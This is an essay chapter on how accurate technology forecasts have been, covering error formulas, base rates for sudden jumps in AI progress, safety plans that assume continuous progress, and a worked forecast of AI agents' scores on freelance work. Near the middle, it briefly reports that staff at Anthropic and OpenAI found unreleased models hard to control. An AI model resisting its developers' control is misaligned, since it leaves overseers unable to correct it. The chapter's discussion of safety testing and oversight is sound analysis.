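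A better-known set of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. Muehlhauser (2017) explains that a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized".

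| Study | Years ahead | Forecasts checked | Successful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mullins | 10 | 47 | 34% |
| Mullins | 11 to 20 | 128 | 33% |
| Mullins | More than 20 | 260 | 36% |
| Albright | Up to 33 | 100 | about 45% |

The success rates in the 2018 study hardly change with the forecast horizon, but the scoring rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast could be off by three years and still count as a success, and a thirty-year forecast could be off by nine. The results therefore suggest that errors in the predicted date grow roughly in proportion to the horizon.

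The study's comparison of methods is weaker. Trend forecasts succeeded 48 percent of the time and expert forecasts only 16 percent, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 document, which may have been a bad one.

Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of their list. If they meant that this many of their forecasts would come true, as Muehlhauser thinks, they were extremely overconfident. About 80 percent of their forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. They correctly forecast direct satellite broadcasts to homes, while human hibernation was among their worst forecasts. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest. Steady trends in computer hardware probably helped, though neither result proves it.

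Some long-range forecasts have done well. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, scored predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and found an average accuracy of 0.76. We can't compare this directly with Mullins's success rates, because the scoring was different. Armies also take decades to develop and replace equipment, so much of what they would use in 2020 may already have been under development in the 1990s.

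The choice of what to forecast seems to have mattered a great deal in AI. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), they correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Most other AI forecasts did badly, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest this was because those forecasts were about machine intelligence in general, which nobody knew how to measure.

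### Heat-assisted hard drives

Even engineers who know how a technology works can be wrong about when it will be ready. Heat-assisted magnetic recording fits more data on a hard disk by heating a tiny spot just before writing to it. In *The Technology Ecosystem*, written around 2012, a committee of the US National Research Council expected the technology to be complete in 2014–2015. Researchers had already shown in the laboratory that it could work, and it had been under development for more than 15 years.

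The drive maker Seagate announced a major line of these drives in January 2024 and began supplying them in volume to large cloud companies around the end of that year. If "complete" meant ready for volume production, the forecast was wrong by about ten years. It would count as more accurate if the word meant a working prototype, which is another reason to define the target first.

The committee had noticed that the new technology was delayed partly because engineers kept finding other ways to fit more data on ordinary drives, which raised the standard it had to reach before anyone would buy it. Predicting when a new drive will catch up therefore requires predicting how fast existing drives will improve, as well as the new one. Suppose a new kind of drive has to become four times better to match existing ones, and improves by 40 percent a year. If existing drives don't improve, it catches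 up in about four years. If they improve by 20 percent a year, it takes nine years, and if they improve by 30 percent a year, it takes almost 19.

The committee also thought that work starting from a scientific discovery could easily take more than 20 years, while work that starts from a use and looks for existing parts would take about two to ten. For example, a better windshield-washer nozzle, which used a known effect in fluids, took less than three years. Heat-assisted recording was achievable in the near term in 2012, but it had started from the science, and its developers still had much to learn about manufacturing it.

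### How far to trust a trend

When a measure has a long enough history, a forecaster can estimate how wrong the trend is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. It changes by the same average amount every year, plus a random shock that later years don't undo. The error in the forecast then has a variance of about

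K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes from which the forecaster estimated the trend. The τ term comes from future shocks, which add up. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated trend, which grows with every year the forecaster extends it.

With ten past observations, the part in brackets is 5 + 25/10 = 7.5 for a forecast five years ahead, and 10 + 100/10 = 20 for one ten years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance:

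| Years ahead | Variance | Typical error | Factor by which the cost is typically out, if K = 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 7.5K² | 2.7K | 1.5 |
| 10 | 20K² | 4.5K | 2.0 |

Farmer and Lafond give a K of 0.15 for solar panels, whose cost fell by about 10 percent a year. At that rate, panels would cost a little over a third as much after ten years. The typical error is a factor of two either way, so they could easily cost anywhere from less than a fifth to nearly three-quarters as much.

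Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies as if they were at various dates in the past. Each forecast used only the five latest yearly changes and looked up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The main reason seems to be that shocks tend to persist, so one unusually good year often follows another. A forecaster who uses the simple formula should therefore increase its estimate of the typical error by about 40 percent.

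Even that may be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole history, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster partway through that history would not have known which ones to drop.

Technologies that improve faster tend to be less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing more than halved every year on average, and its K was 0.83. A ten-year forecast of that cost from ten observations would typically be off by a factor of about 40. Many measures of AI have improved at least as fast and have shorter histories.

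### Base rates and continuity in AI

Trends don't show whether AI is more likely than other technologies to jump. AI Impacts considered this question in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* and found no convincing argument that a large jump is much more likely than the low base rate implies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.

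One argument for a sudden jump is that humans became far more capable than other apes quickly by evolutionary standards, so a small improvement to AI might have an equally large effect. AI Impacts replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build rockets or run companies, whereas AI developers work directly on useful abilities and so should find more of the intermediate steps. Another argument is that AI will help to improve AI. AI Impacts replied that many feedback loops exist and very few become fast enough to dominate everything else.

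The base rate is not certain enough for this argument. Grace gives the chance of a jump equal to a century's progress as 0.1 percent for each year of a trend, but 1.4 percent for each new record. If an AI measure reaches ten new records a year, the per-record rate implies about a 13 percent chance of such a jump every year. The per-year rate is probably too low for AI because people try so many things, and the per-record rate is probably too high because each record is usually a small step. Grace also found that trends that had kept a consistent straight-line or exponential shape were about half as likely to contain jumps as other trends, so a steady past is a reason to lower the estimate.

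The reply about feedback loops is now weaker, because METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that such a loop has started to matter. But METR found an acceleration, while AI Impacts was arguing about jumps.

Google DeepMind builds its safety plans on a similar view. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. It assumes this partly because AI progress has not appeared to make such jumps. The researchers also argue that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that could replace all human work, any safety plan its developers had made would very likely have missed some major problem.

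If progress is continuous, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and correct wrong assumptions as they find them. They can also prepare for the next few increases in scale now and for much more powerful systems later.

The assumption does not limit how fast progress can be in calendar time. Shah and colleagues think automated research could plausibly set off a runaway feedback loop, which would leave people very little time to notice and fix problems. They suggest that AI may then have to take over more of the safety work.

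That is also where the assumption seems most vulnerable. If developers prepare for the next three generations of models, they have three years when a generation takes a year, but only three months when it takes a month. Some safety tests need people's time or need a model to be in use for a while, and those can't all go twelve times faster, so testing could fall behind even if progress is continuous.

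Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that the decisive system may come from an approach few people are watching. A forecaster who takes this objection seriously should assign that possibility a separate probability, because it can't be measured from trends in today's models.

The events of 2026 mostly support continuity in general capabilities, since broad scores of released models rose without a break. But the surge in mathematics shows that a particular ability can still improve suddenly. This doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues' assumption, which concerns general capabilities, but a dangerous ability could surge in the same way. Weaker versions also came before the unreleased models that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly found hard to control, which gave the developers a chance to learn, though they still had to learn fast enough.

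### A worked forecast

One example is a forecast of whether AI will be able to do half of a set of freelance jobs by December 31, 2027. The measure is the success rate on the Remote Labor Index, and the target is 50 percent with an agent the public can use. The observer is someone who reads the published scores.

The missing parts include better vision, since many of the projects involve drawings or animation. Agents also need to recognize when their own work is poor and keep a long project consistent. Developers have partial solutions to all of these problems, so the target is achievable in the near term.

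The slowest necessary loop is probably the one in which a client or an expert looks at a finished drawing and says what is wrong with it. This takes hours or days, which is slower than checking a proof but fast enough for many rounds of improvement in a year.

There is a threshold too, because one serious mistake can make a whole project unacceptable. If a project contains h serious mistakes on average, and they occur at random, the chance that it contains none is

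e^(−h)

The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index began in October 2025, which corresponds to 3.7 serious mistakes per project. Claude Fable 5, which people were using by July 2026, scored 15.8 percent, which corresponds to 1.85. So the number of mistakes halved in roughly nine months. It has to fall to 0.69 for a score of 50 percent. The result depends heavily on how long each halving takes from July 2026 onward:

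| Time to halve the mistakes | Score at the end of 2027 | Score reaches 50 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 78% | March 2027 |
| 9 months | 62% | August 2027 |
| 12 months | 51% | December 2027 |
| 18 months | 39% | August 2028 |

Two scores make a very poor trend. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives an idea of how poor, although they developed it for costs. In their data, K was on average 0.02 plus about three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. Mistakes fell at a rate of 0.92 a year in logarithms, so K would be about 0.72. With τ at 1.46 years and only nine months of history, the typical error is

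0.72 × √(1.46 + 1.46²/0.75) ≈ 1.5

which is a factor of about 4.4 in the number of mistakes. The likely range for the score at the end of 2027 therefore runs from 12 to 90 percent. The chance of reaching 50 percent is about 60 percent, or odds of 1.5 to 1.

The trend already includes the effect of money and attention, which arrived long ago, so the forecast needs adjusting only for three other considerations. In the table below, a factor under 1 makes success less likely.

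| Judgment | Factor | Reason to change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The remaining projects are harder than the ones agents can already do | 0.7 | New models do as well on visual projects as on the rest |
| Companies may keep their best models from the public | 0.7 | Companies announce release dates, or longer delays |
| AI will speed up research further | 1.3 | New measurements show the pace rising or staying level |

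Multiplying 1.5 by all three factors gives odds of about 0.96 to 1, or a 49 percent chance. Someone who thinks companies will release their models as usual can leave out the 0.7 and get 58 percent. The trend also implies a score of about 28 percent for the best public agent in early December 2026. If the latest score is very different, a forecaster should recalculate the halving time before arguing about the other judgments.

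A ten-year jump in the score is practically impossible on this index. At the current pace, ten years of progress would reduce mistakes about 10,000-fold, and the resulting score would be indistinguishable from a perfect one. Two years of progress would reduce mistakes about sixfold. Starting from 28 percent, a two-year jump would require one new agent to score about 82 percent.

No survey gives a base rate for two-year jumps in a field moving this fast. A sixfold gain is somewhat larger than the fourfold gain in speed from the first nonstop Atlantic flight, so AI Impacts' large jumps are the closest comparison. Grace's rate per record implies an 8 percent chance if the index sets six new records by the end of 2027, while the rate per year implies 0.1 percent. Since AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, 2 percent is a reasonable starting point.

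Better vision could make many kinds of project acceptable at once, which might double the odds. The number of companies already working on agents might halve them, because one newcomer is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest. Long gaps between public releases might double them again, if progress speeds up during those gaps. This gives the public about a 4 percent chance of seeing a two-year jump. The developers' staff would see the intermediate models, so their chance of seeing such a jump stays at about 2 percent.
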